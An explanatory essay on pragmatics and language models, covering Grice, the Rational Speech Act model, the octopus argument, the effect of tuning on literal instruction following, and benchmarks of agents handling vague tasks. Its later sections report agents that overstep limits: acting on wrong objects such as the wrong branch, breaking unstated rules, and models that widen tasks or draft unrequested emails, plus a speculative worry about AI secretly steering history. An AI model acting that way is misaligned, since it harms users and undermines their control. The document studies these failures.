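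The philosopher Paul Grice had explained why such answers fail. Under his cooperative principle, people expect each other to contribute what the conversation's purpose requires. Under his maxims, speakers should say what they believe to be true, give as much information as the listener needs and no more, stay relevant, and be clear and brief. Because listeners expect speakers to follow these maxims, they can work out messages that a speaker implies without saying, which Grice called implicatures. Pragmatics is the study of how listeners get from words and context to what a speaker means.

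*The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Esther, who invites Juan to a party on Friday. He replies, "I have to work." He hasn't literally said whether he is coming, but Esther assumes that his reply is relevant, knows that people can't usually work and go to a party at the same time, and concludes that he is declining. Similarly, "I wore gloves" can mean "no" when someone is asked whether they left fingerprints. Faint praise depends on the maxim about giving enough information. If someone praises a colleague only for being on time, listeners suspect that there was nothing better to report.

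Orders also depend on this kind of inference. In an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, a builder shouts "Slab!" and a workmate brings one, although the word only names an object.

### The arithmetic of "some"

The Rational Speech Act model restates Grice's account in terms of probability. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) describes its basic form, which has three steps.

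Suppose Ann says, "I ate some of the cookies." Strictly speaking, her sentence is true even if she ate them all, because anyone who ate all the cookies also ate some. But most listeners would expect a few to be left.

The model begins with a literal listener, who rules out any situation in which the sentence would be false and infers nothing more:

$$L_0(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\,T(u,s).$$

Here $u$ is the utterance, $s$ is a possible situation, and $P(s)$ is the prior, the probability the listener gave that situation before hearing the utterance. $T(u,s)$ is 1 if the utterance is true in that situation and 0 if it is false. With equal priors, a literal listener who hears "some" gives each situation a probability of 1/2, and one who hears "all" is certain that Ann ate them all.

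Next comes a speaker, who knows what happened and chooses words by how well they would inform the literal listener:

$$S_1(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\ln L_0(s \mid u) - C(u)]\big).$$

$C(u)$ is the cost of an utterance, such as its length, and the rationality parameter $\alpha$ controls how strongly the speaker favours the better choice. With no costs and $\alpha = 1$, the speaker chooses each utterance in proportion to $L_0(s \mid u)$. When Ann has eaten only some of the cookies, "all" would be false, so she always says "some". When she has eaten them all, $L_0(s \mid u)$ is 1 for "all" and 1/2 for "some", so she says "all" with probability 2/3 and "some" with probability 1/3.

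Finally, a pragmatic listener reasons back from Ann's words to what she probably did:

$$L_1(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\,S_1(u \mid s).$$

With equal priors, the probability that she left some cookies is

$$L_1(\text{some but not all} \mid \text{“some”}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times 1}{\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac13} = \frac34.$$

The probability that Ann left any has risen from 1/2 to 3/4, although the literal meaning of "some" is the same. It rises because the listener reasons that Ann would probably have said "all" if she had eaten them all. If she chooses her words more carefully, with $\alpha$ at 4, the probability is 17/18, or about 94%. Background knowledge can also lower this probability. If the pragmatic listener knows that Ann finishes nine packets out of ten, and nothing else in the original example changes, it falls to 1/4.

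The cost term helps explain why people leave so much out of their instructions. Suppose Mickey's listener is already 99% sure that he doesn't want a flood. "Fill the cauldron" then scores $\ln 0.99$, or about −0.01, for conveying that part of his wish. Adding "and don't flood the workshop" would raise the score to 0, so Mickey should leave out the extra words if their cost term is greater than 0.01. The short order works because the listener already knows what people usually want, information that the broom's program lacks.

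### What the next word depends on

Suppose that in stories where Esther asks whether Juan is coming and he replies "I have to work", she sounds disappointed 95 times out of 100 and tells him when to arrive the other five times. A predictor that can't tell whether Juan is coming might give each continuation a probability of 50%. Pretraining penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what came next, so this predictor's average penalty is 1 bit. A predictor that recognises the refusal and gives disappointment a probability of 95% has an average penalty of 0.29 bits. Training adjusts the network to lower the penalty, so it favours any internal calculation that separates refusals from acceptances, without anyone having to label Juan's reply as a refusal.

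Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, makes the general argument. People have beliefs and desires, form an intention to communicate something, and produce words that carry out the intention. The model gets only the words, but the same intention lies behind the words so far and the words to come. If $i$ stands for what the writer might be trying to do, then

$$P(\text{next} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_i P(\text{next} \mid i, \text{text})\;P(i \mid \text{text}).$$

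The last factor is an inference about the writer's intention, much like the pragmatic listener's inference about Ann. Beliefs matter as well as desires. In one of Andreas's examples, Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, a version of GPT-3 had Pat predict that the two objects would fall at the same rate. When the prompt said that Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model had Pat predict that the ball would land first, then explained why this was wrong.

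The equation doesn't prove that a network calculates the sum. A network could in principle predict well from a vast store of phrases, with nothing inside it that corresponds to an intention. Andreas therefore trained a small network on an artificial encyclopedia in which he controlled what the authors believed. A third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and the rest believed both, even where the two sets contradicted each other. Each of the 10,000 articles listed ten statements by one unnamed author. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state partway through an article. When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first type of author, it produced articles consistent with that type's beliefs 89% of the time.

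Something similar happened with real text. Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. One unit in the network tracked whether a reviewer was praising or complaining, and predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or hostile reviews. Andreas admits that praise and complaint are crude intentions, and he found only narrow parts of a full account of a writer's mind.

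Learning to predict text teaches a model to continue the writing of honest and dishonest people alike, and gives it no reason to side with the person it is reading. Andreas describes tests on questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. A model answered about 38% of them truthfully with an ordinary prompt, 58% with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and below 20% with a prompt full of conspiracy theories.

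### Looking for intent inside newer models

Later researchers have studied whether chat models represent a user's intention. For *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) wrote messages in which someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. Both kinds end with the same words, and only an earlier clause shows which response the sender wants. Kwon then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, on the model's state just before it replied.

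In six open models from four families, the probe identified the sender's wish perfectly, even for phrasings not seen in training. A classifier that only counted words did no better than chance. In two models that had been pretrained but not instruction-tuned, the probe was still 99% accurate. This suggests that the models had already learned the distinction from predicting text.

These senders had said what they wanted, so Kwon also tried messages that only hinted at it. Saying that a birdhouse is a birthday present for the sender's mother suggests that the sender wants appreciation, while saying that it is going in a portfolio suggests that they want scrutiny. The probe was 87% to 95% accurate on these messages, compared with 65% for counting words. This result is weaker than the first because what these senders want is easier to guess from their vocabulary.

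A probe can pick up information that a model never uses. To test for this, Kwon changed one model's internal activity along a direction related to the one the probe had found. Without the change, the model respected a wish for recognition in 65% of its replies and offered unwanted feedback in the rest. The change raised the figure to 98%. So the internal activity affects behaviour, though the experiment covers only one pair of wishes and Kwon had to search for a direction that worked.

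There is comparable evidence about beliefs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Zhu and colleagues gave two small models stories about people with mistaken beliefs. Using probes of the models' internal activity, the researchers could separately detect what the character believed and what was true. Altering that activity changed the models' answers, even on kinds of question the probes had not been trained on. Other researchers found that these internal records of other people's beliefs shifted with changes of wording that should have made no difference.

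### The octopus on the cable

Before most of this evidence existed, the linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that training on text could not produce such understanding. They defined meaning as a relation between expressions and the intentions people use them to convey, so understanding an expression requires recovering the intention behind it. Such intentions are about something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. A model trained only on form (the words themselves) is given the expressions but never the intentions, so Bender and Koller concluded that it has no way to learn how the two match.

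They illustrated this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and linked by a telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and impersonates B. It gets through small talk, because a pleasant reply needn't depend on any particular fact about the islands. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it, the octopus has no idea what a coconut or a rope is. It answers "Cool idea, great job!" because B often said that, and A supplies the meaning herself. But when a bear attacks A and she begs for help in making a weapon from some sticks, which are all she has, the octopus can't help her.

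Bender and Koller also imagined a model trained on all the Java programs on the website GitHub, but never on what any program does when it runs. They wrote that it would be absurd to expect the model to run a program, because the training data leave out what it would need to do so. They held that English text leaves out the world in the same way. Children learn language from people who attend to the same objects they do, not from words alone.

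Bender and Koller accepted that whatever the octopus learned would reflect the islanders' intentions, and that models pick up something useful but incomplete from text. Their opponents think that much more of what people mean can be recovered from it.

### How much meaning leaves a trace in text

One objection to Bender and Koller's argument is that its conclusion is built into its definition of understanding. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that if understanding means connecting words to intentions outside language, a system that handles only words fails automatically. That is fair, but it doesn't address the bear example, where Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus's behaviour would break down.

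Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, dispute this definition of meaning. They argue that a word's meaning comes mostly from its relations to other concepts and only partly, if at all, from the objects it refers to. People understand "justice", and even "aphid-sized accordion", without having an object to point to. They also understand "postage stamp", although no physical feature is essential to one. A stamp could be made of glass, be bigger than a house, or exist only online. It is a stamp because someone pays for it to get a letter delivered, and text is full of such connections.

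Piantadosi and Hill also explain how the connections could be recovered. Astronomers can infer gravity from measurements of the moon's movements because gravity produces them. Similarly, human thought produced the text, so a learner may be able to work back from text to some of the thought. They point out that mathematicians can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a system with many dimensions from a record of just one, so limited data can contain more than they seem to. But researchers have to find out by experiment how much of human thought survives in text.

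The experiments so far are encouraging. van Duijn and colleagues report that in models trained only on text, the relations between colour words match the way people see colours. In another study, researchers gave GPT-3 a few examples of direction words, such as "left" and "north", in a grid drawn with text, and it then used other direction words correctly. It still did so when they rotated the whole grid, but not when they scrambled the directions. The model seems to have learned from text how directions relate to each other, so it needed only a few examples to connect them to a particular space. The octopus might likewise need to see only a few objects before it could find the coconut.

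Another reply goes back to Grice. If a writer says "I have two cats", the next sentence won't be "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it, and probably won't be "I have a cat", which adds nothing. "One is orange" would be fine. The order of sentences therefore contains evidence about which statements entail others, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that if every writer weighed information against cost, as the Rational Speech Acts speaker does, then sentence $x$ would entail sentence $y$ exactly when

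$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\$)}.$$

Here $p(xy)$ is the probability of $x$ followed by $y$, and the dollar sign marks the end of a text. Roughly, the formula tests whether saying $y$ after $x$ is as redundant as saying $y$ twice. A perfect predictor of such writers would contain enough information to determine whether one text entails another, even though it had been trained only on text.

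Real writers repeat themselves more than this test assumes. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied a version of it to models such as Llama 2. The test detected entailment better than chance, but mostly through the reverse of the expected pattern, with sentences more likely to appear if earlier ones entailed them. The researchers then checked books, news, reviews and other text and found that between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences repeated something the previous five had already established. Speakers who avoided redundancy would do this less than once in 10,000 sentences. People restate things, often to explain them. So the probabilities carry information about meaning, but Grice's ideal speaker is too simple a guide to it. Entailment is also part of literal meaning, which is only the starting point for working out what someone wants.

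### What the success of later models settles

Bender and Koller prompted GPT-2, a 2019 model, with the bear emergency, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice. They had also argued that a system without meaning would need to memorise an endless list of exchanges, because people always have new things to say. This argument has held up badly, since models now answer requests that nobody has made before.

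Predicting text can teach a language model what people mean partly because its data is much richer than that of the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment. The octopus heard only two people chat, while a language model is trained on survival manuals, novels and arguments between strangers. Those texts often describe a request, what someone did about it and whether the person who asked was pleased. A story in which a man orders coffee and gets a sack of raw beans will probably also mention his annoyance. This is still only text, but it describes both what people say and what they intend by it, the pair that Bender and Koller said was missing.

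However, the success of chatbots is not a clean test of training on form alone, because post-training adds human judgements of their answers and many of them also learn from images. Bender and Koller explicitly excluded systems with such extra information from their argument. Kwon's models without instruction tuning come closer to a fair test, and the probe found the sender's wish in them.

Success on most requests doesn't show that a model grasps meaning as reliably as a person does. van Duijn and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. Reasoning models do much better, though likely answers still help them. Other models correctly defined a rhyme scheme and then failed to use it. In a 2022 survey, about half of the researchers in the field agreed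 that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Part of their disagreement is over the word "understand", but however that is resolved, the fear of AI that obeys too literally is about whether its actions cause harm that nobody intended.

The octopus argument is strongest where an intention depends on facts that the words don't contain. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, put this into mathematics. Let $M$ be the intended meaning, $U$ the utterance and $C$ the context, and let $H$ measure uncertainty in bits. Then

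$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U).$$

The left side is the listener's uncertainty after hearing the words alone. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain if the listener also knew the context, and the second is the uncertainty that the context would remove. Suppose "Slab!" is equally likely to mean "bring me a slab" or "look out for that slab", and anyone on the building site can tell which. The words alone then leave 1 bit of uncertainty, and the context removes all of it. Someone who has only the word can't guess which meaning is intended better than chance, however much they have read.

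To test this, Cheng and Cotterell used about 900,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers often drop a pronoun when the scene makes it obvious, and a fifth of these lines lacked one. Copying the pronoun when it was there and guessing "I" when it wasn't gave the right answer 85% of the time. Classifiers that used the internal activity of language models did little better, and none exceeded the calculated ceiling of about 93%.

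The limit also applies to people who see only a single line. It shrinks when someone puts the context into words, and a current model can read a long conversation or a folder of documents before it answers. Agents can also learn by acting. An agent that deletes a file and then can't open it has learned something about deletion from the computer itself. But a model that only reads text can learn that people hate floods without learning that this particular cauldron has a leak.

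## How much of the understanding comes from imitating human text?

Pretraining and post-training both shape a chatbot's behaviour, so its skill at working out what people mean could come from either. Two studies compared models that had only been pretrained with models that had been trained further, and reached conflicting conclusions. One attributed the skill to instruction tuning, while the other found that much of it was present before any tuning.

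### Yes or no

Ruis and colleagues used 600 exchanges like the one between Esther and Juan, in which an indirect reply means yes or no. They made two versions of each exchange, one ending with "which means yes" and the other with "which means no", and counted a model as right if it gave the correct ending the higher probability. They couldn't see GPT-4's probabilities, so they had it write the answer. Guessing would score 50%, and people averaged 86.2%.

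GPT-3, which had only been pretrained, scored 57.7%, and GPT-4 scored 81.8%. Ruis and colleagues credited the improvement to instruction tuning in which every training example has its own instruction. Tuning with one instruction per dataset seemed to do little, since the better of two such models scored 60.8%. Tuning on dialogue did not help either, and BlenderBot, which was trained that way, scored 53.4%.

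The closest thing to a controlled comparison used two versions of a 52-billion-parameter model from Cohere. The pretrained version scored 58.5% and the instruction-tuned version 60.2%, which is almost the same. With one solved example in the prompt, the pretrained version scored 63.0% and the tuned version 72.8%. Ruis and colleagues doubted that one example could teach a model about implicature, so they gave the tuned version examples with random answers. Its scores did not fall, so the example had apparently only shown the model what form of answer to give.

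A low score on this test can therefore mean that a model doesn't recognise the format. GPT-3 rose to 68.7% with five examples, perhaps because they made the format clear, although the researchers ran the random-answer check only on tuned models. They also said they could not be certain that instruction tuning was the cause, because the companies keep their training details secret.

### Explaining a reply

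Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) could examine more of the training process in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*. They tested 22 open models, counting the versions saved after pretraining, instruction tuning (which they call supervised tuning) and preference training as separate models.

In one test item, two colleagues are leaving work on a Friday, and one asks whether the other is going to the gym. The reply might be "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up", or it might be "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both mean yes. The model had to write a paragraph explaining what the speaker intended by one reply and why someone might prefer it to the other. GPT-4.1 then compared the paragraph with a reference explanation and scored it out of ten.

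Pretrained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters averaged about 6, and preference-trained models generally scored 8 or more. In one example, a guest arrives two hours late for dinner, and the host says sarcastically how glad he is that she could fit them in. She answers that it's a good thing she is fashionably late. A pretrained model's paragraph about this exchange received a middling 5. It identified the humour but misread her reply as an expression of gratitude.

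GPT-4.1 also compared the versions of each model in pairs. The version from each stage of training usually beat the one before. For example, the supervised-tuned version of OLMo-2 7B beat the pretrained version in 73.1% of comparisons. But the pretrained version of the largest OLMo-2 model, with 32 billion parameters, beat its supervised-tuned version by 56.7% to 43.2%. Preference training then produced a version that beat the supervised-tuned one 92.3% of the time. Supervised tuning evidently doesn't always improve a model's explanations, though the pretrained version beat the supervised-tuned one for only one of the six models tested at every stage.

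### Why the two studies disagree

Yu and colleagues also ran the yes-or-no test on newer pretrained models, without examples in the prompt. The table combines some of their scores with earlier scores from Ruis and colleagues. The last column shows how much of the gap between guessing (50%) and the human average each score covers.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Distance from guessing to people |
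|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Pretraining only | 57.7% | 21% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Pretraining only | 63.8% | 38% |
| OLMo-2 7B | Pretraining only | 71.7% | 60% |
| OLMo-2 32B | Pretraining only | 75.5% | 70% |
| text-davinci-001 | Instruction-tuned | 72.3% | 62% |
| GPT-4 | Instruction-tuned | 81.8% | 88% |

Much of the disagreement therefore comes from which models the researchers tested. A pretrained model from the newer group does about as well as text-davinci-001, one of OpenAI's early instruction-tuned models. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion, so something about pretraining other than model size had improved.

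Yu and colleagues suggest that the amount of training data matters. On their own ten-point test, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 6.48, while an OLMo-2 model with 7 billion scored 6.13. The Qwen3 model had trained on 36 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) and the OLMo-2 model on 4 trillion. But different developers built the two models and chose different text, so the comparison doesn't separate the amount of data from its quality. The evidence on model size is clearer because it comes from two Llama 3.1 models trained on the same text. The one with 70 billion parameters beat the one with 8 billion in 66% of comparisons.

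Newer models' training text may also include material that GPT-3's did not. By the time developers trained these models, people had posted many chatbot conversations online. The yes-or-no exchanges had been public since 2020, so some models may have been trained on them too. Part of a newer pretrained model's score could therefore come from imitating tuned models or from training on the test questions.

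The format of the tests accounts for some of the remaining difference. A model that partly understands a reply can get 6 out of 10 for an explanation, but a yes-or-no answer is either right or wrong. The prompts also differed. For the explanations, Yu and colleagues used a template that Lin and colleagues designed to draw useful answers from models without instruction tuning. It opens with a description of an assistant and some sample answers, none of them about this task. A pretrained model can continue the text by answering the new question in the same manner, which is a kind of instruction following that it learned without a separate training stage.

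Prompting can also improve a tuned model's performance. In one of the yes-or-no exchanges, someone asks whether there is a bus to the station and hears, "You can't rely on it," which implies that there is a bus. GPT-4 got this wrong under all six wordings of the test, even with five solved examples. When the examples included written reasoning, it got the answer right under five of the six wordings, and its overall score rose to 86.5%, equal to the human score.

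The marks out of ten are limited evidence. GPT-4o wrote the replies and reference explanations for 1,298 items, and three of the researchers kept the 650 that all three approved. GPT-4.1 marked the answers. Both are OpenAI chatbots, so a model that has learned to explain things like a chatbot may gain marks for the resemblance. Human marks for a sample of the explanations agreed fairly well with GPT-4.1's, with correlations from 0.65 to 0.85. The averages also leave out incoherent answers, which pretrained models often produce, so those models' average of 6 out of 10 covers only their coherent answers.

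The test also covers only explanations. In another item, a house painter with a heavy tray of paints calls to his brother, "Can you move the ladder?" Three versions of OLMo-2 7B explained why the brother might reply that he'll get it out of the way right now, and all three recognised an offer of help. The item did not test how the models would carry out such a request themselves, including what they would do if someone was standing on the ladder.

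### Tuning is imitation too

Even a perfect comparison of training stages would show only when a model gained its understanding, not that it could have done so without human communication, because post-training is full of that too. The sample answers in supervised tuning come from people, or from models that learned from people. In preference training, each choice between two answers carries information about what the request meant. Reward from automatic tests depends less on human communication, although people usually decide what to test.

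Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025) show in *Understand the Implication* how much this later teaching can add. They argue that ordinary text seldom explains how a listener works out the meaning of an indirect reply. For example, someone asked "Can you make a cake?" might answer "Can birds fly?" The listener has to see that birds obviously can, and that the speaker means the same about making the cake.

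The researchers started with indirect replies that people had already labelled yes or no, and had GPT-4o-mini write more, along with a short explanation of each correct label. They also wanted mistaken explanations for preference training, but when they asked GPT-4o-mini to justify a wrong label, it mostly justified the right one. A linguist wrote 50 templates for plausible misunderstandings instead.

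Small models with 1 to 2 billion parameters were 11.12 points more accurate when trained on labels with explanations than on labels alone. They also gained 16.1% on related tasks absent from the training, such as working out what words like "here" and "tomorrow" refer to. The best of these small models did about as well as a Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters that had not been trained for the task.

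So post-training can add a good deal of skill, at least in small models. But in this study the added skill came from human labels, a linguist's templates, and explanations by a model that had learned from human text. Neither this study nor the two comparisons removed human communication from training entirely, so we can't tell from them how much understanding would remain without it.

### How literally a model reads

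Post-training also affects what a model does with the understanding it has. Suppose someone asks for the first heading of a document to be in bold, and the model thinks there is a probability $p$ that they want all the headings in bold. If $L$ is the cost of doing too little and $M$ is the cost of doing too much, the model should change all the headings when

$$p > \frac{M}{L+M}.$$

Suppose $p$, the probability that the user wants every heading changed, is 0.7. If training penalised both mistakes equally, the threshold is 0.5, and the model should change every heading. If training penalised unrequested changes three times as heavily as missed ones, the threshold is 0.75, and the model should change only the first heading, even though it understands the user equally well.

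Something like this seems to have happened to Claude. When Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4.7 model in April 2026, it warned users that prompts written for earlier models might produce unexpected results. Those models had interpreted instructions loosely or skipped parts of them, whereas Opus 4.7 "takes the instructions literally". Anthropic presented this as an improvement, and to some extent it must be, because a model that skips part of an instruction is no closer to the intended meaning than a literal one. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Opus 4.7* advises people to reread their standing instructions, since the model may now follow a phrase such as "be brief" more precisely.

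Its successor was literal too. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, that model doesn't extend an instruction from one item to another or infer requests that the user didn't make. Users who want a format throughout a document should ask for it in "every section, not just the first one". According to the guide, when developers tell the model to review code and report only serious problems, it may search as thoroughly as before, find minor bugs and leave them out of its report. This follows the instruction, but a developer who wrote it for a less literal model may have been relying on hearing about some of those bugs. The model is most literal when the user sets it to do less reasoning.

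Anthropic doesn't explain in its guides what caused the change. Poorer comprehension is unlikely, because Opus 4.7 was more capable than the model before it. Post-training is a more likely cause. Anthropic had already said that it trained its Claude 4 models to follow instructions more precisely, and that customers who liked the way older models went "above and beyond" might now have to ask for it.

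A prompt can have a similar effect without any training. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* describes a user who asks, "can you suggest some changes", and gets only suggestions, though they may have wanted Claude to make the changes. Anthropic offers developers two alternative paragraphs to add to their prompts. One tells the model to infer the most useful action and take it, and the other to leave files alone unless the user clearly asks for changes. Depending on which paragraph the developer adds, the same model can treat the user's question as an order or as a request for advice.

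Later Claude models have not consistently become more literal. *Prompting best practices* covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, but its summary of their differences mentions literal instruction following only for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, that model may still take "only report high-severity issues" literally, but it can also add steps nobody requested or apply its own view of what the task should be. Claude Fable 5 occasionally drafts an email nobody wanted, according to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*.

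The newer models also seem to need fewer explicit instructions. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code, its programming tool, for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Giving Fable 5 the reason for a request helps. In an example from the general guide, a bare ban on ellipses works less well than an explanation that a speech program will read the text aloud and can't pronounce them. The explanation also lets a model avoid other symbols the program can't pronounce.

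OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* describes the model as reading prompts in "a literal and thorough manner", but recommends that developers state the result they want and leave the steps to the model. A model can thus follow a request strictly and still use its judgement about how to carry it out.

### Written rules for reading instructions

The companies also publish documents about how their models should behave, and Anthropic trains Claude on one of them, *Claude's Constitution*. When Anthropic published a new version in January 2026, it explained that it wanted Claude to apply broad principles in unfamiliar situations instead of mechanically following rules, which can work badly when followed too rigidly. The constitution therefore gives reasons for its instructions. It keeps fixed rules for some especially dangerous matters, where it is more important that people can predict and test the model's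 behavior.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI says that when instructions conflict, a model should put the "letter and spirit" of the higher-ranking one first. It also says an agent given an incomplete instruction should fill in the details itself while carefully controlling real-world side effects. Under that rule, Mickey wouldn't have to tell the broom how many buckets to fetch, and the broom would have to keep the water off the floor.

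These documents also depend on imitation pretraining. They are long prose explanations of purposes and exceptions, and a model that hadn't already learned to read such prose could make little use of them.

The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, agrees that the spec needs models to follow the spirit of their instructions, and that language models are good at this. But he doubts that "do what I mean" will be enough once systems are much more capable. He compares the problem to Isaac Asimov's fiction, in which robots start with a rule against harming people, infer a duty to humanity as a whole, and end up secretly steering its history. A system that acts on the purpose it sees behind its orders can depart much further from them than one that follows them literally.

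Claude Opus 5's habit of widening its tasks is a very mild case. Anthropic suggests correcting it with another written instruction, under which the model should say in a sentence if a request seems mistaken and then do the task as asked.

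## How often do today's AI agents do what was meant?

The tests of indirect replies measured whether models could identify what a speaker meant, but an agent also has to act on its interpretation. An agent consists of a language model and a harness, an ordinary program that gives the model tools such as a browser or a command line, carries out the model's actions and returns the results. If a chatbot misreads a request, the user usually sees a bad answer and asks again, but an agent that misreads one may delete files before the user notices.

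### More steps and fewer questions

Agents encounter more unstated conditions than chatbots do, partly because their tasks are longer. Suppose a task involves 50 decisions that the user didn't mention, and the agent has a 99% chance of making each one the way the user would want. If those chances are independent, the agent gets all 50 right only about 60% of the time.

Many of these decisions aren't visible at the start. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed details from database tasks and gave Claude Opus 4.6 a way to ask about them. It asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the written task. A request to count "quick pit stops", for example, may look complete until someone writing the query needs to know how many seconds count as quick.

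Agents also have permission to take real actions, so a wrong guess has real effects. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that each question an agent asks during a long job interrupts a person, delays the work, and lowers the user's confidence. Users may also stop reading what they approve. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that users of its Claude Code tool approve 93% of the tool's permission requests.

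A simple rule describes when a question is worth its cost. If $p$ is the probability that the agent's guess is right, $L$ is the cost of a wrong guess and $c$ is the cost of asking, the agent should ask when

$$(1-p)\,L > c.$$

Suppose the agent is 90% sure which folder the user wants deleted, and answering a question would take the user one minute. If a wrong deletion would take five minutes to repair, the expected loss from going ahead is half a minute, so the agent should go ahead. If it would take 1,000 minutes to repair, the expected loss is 100 minutes, so the agent should ask.

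### Asking and guessing

In the full HiL-Bench test, people removed three to five details from each of 300 programming and database tasks, or made them vague, choosing details that an agent could neither look up nor easily guess. Agents could ask a simulated colleague questions, but it answered only those about these details. Models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts when given all the details, but only 4% to 24% when they had to decide for themselves what to ask.

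Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the database tasks, where its success rate fell from 90.7% to 39.3%. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 asked about only 22.7% of the gaps, and its success rate fell from 86.0% to 17.3%. The scoring is harsh because missing a single detail fails the task. An agent with an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps will find all four in only 14% of attempts.

An agent could find more gaps by asking about everything, so Trinh and colleagues also scored the questions. With $R$ as the share of gaps that the agent asked about and $P$ as the share of its questions that were relevant, the score is

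$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps in its instructions resolves 80% of the gaps, but only 8% of its questions are useful. Its score, the harmonic mean of those two percentages, is 14.5%. The best result was Claude's 57.5% on the database tasks.

When instructions are incomplete, an agent can recover much of the lost performance if it asks the user questions. Pu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 on one set of tool-using tasks that it could always solve with complete instructions. Removing one detail cut its success rate to 60.5%, and letting it question a simulated user raised that to 73.7%. With two details removed, asking questions raised its success rate from 38.7% to 80.6%. GPT-5.2 asked too much and Gemini models too little. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of vague programming requests, found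 that interaction with the user improved performance by up to 74%.

Developers can train agents to ask for clarification when instructions are vague. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained this way, which asked a question in response to 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask in about 84% of all cases, including clear ones. Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions. The model also completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and database tasks.

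Without such training, agents often guess which object a request refers to and act on that guess. Ji and colleagues tested this with 69 routine jobs in running software systems, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service. They varied the wording of each request but kept the system and the correct action the same, which produced 2,208 prompts. When the request named the exact object, the agents that acted did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of runs. When it used a phrase such as "the old one" and several objects fitted, they did so in only 8.6% of runs and acted on a wrong object in 75.1%.

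Depending on the model and harness, agents asked a question in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs. One model asked in 31.8% of runs under its developer's own harness and 10.5% under another. The size of the possible damage hardly affected the agents' behavior. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it could spread through a shared or live system, although under the rule above, a larger $L$ should produce more questions. Most of the models were small, so the exact rates may not apply to the strongest agents.

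### Goals, facts and rules

How an agent handles a gap in its instructions depends on what is missing. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 complete tasks and made the goal, context or rules either ambiguous or absent. They ran five models in four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total. A run succeeded if the agent finished the original task and followed the original rules.

| What was unclear | Finished the task | Kept the rules | Did both | Estimate if questions got answers |
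|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Rules ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

An agent usually fails to finish a task without a clear goal, and the user will notice. When it isn't told the rules, it finishes as often as it would otherwise but breaks them nearly every time, so the user may see only a completed task.

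The zero in the last row overstates the agents' failure to infer what people want, because some rules don't follow from common sense but are facts about an organisation that somebody has to mention. In one scheduling task, for example, the researchers removed a ban on opening certain protected material. A new employee who had never heard of the ban might open it too.

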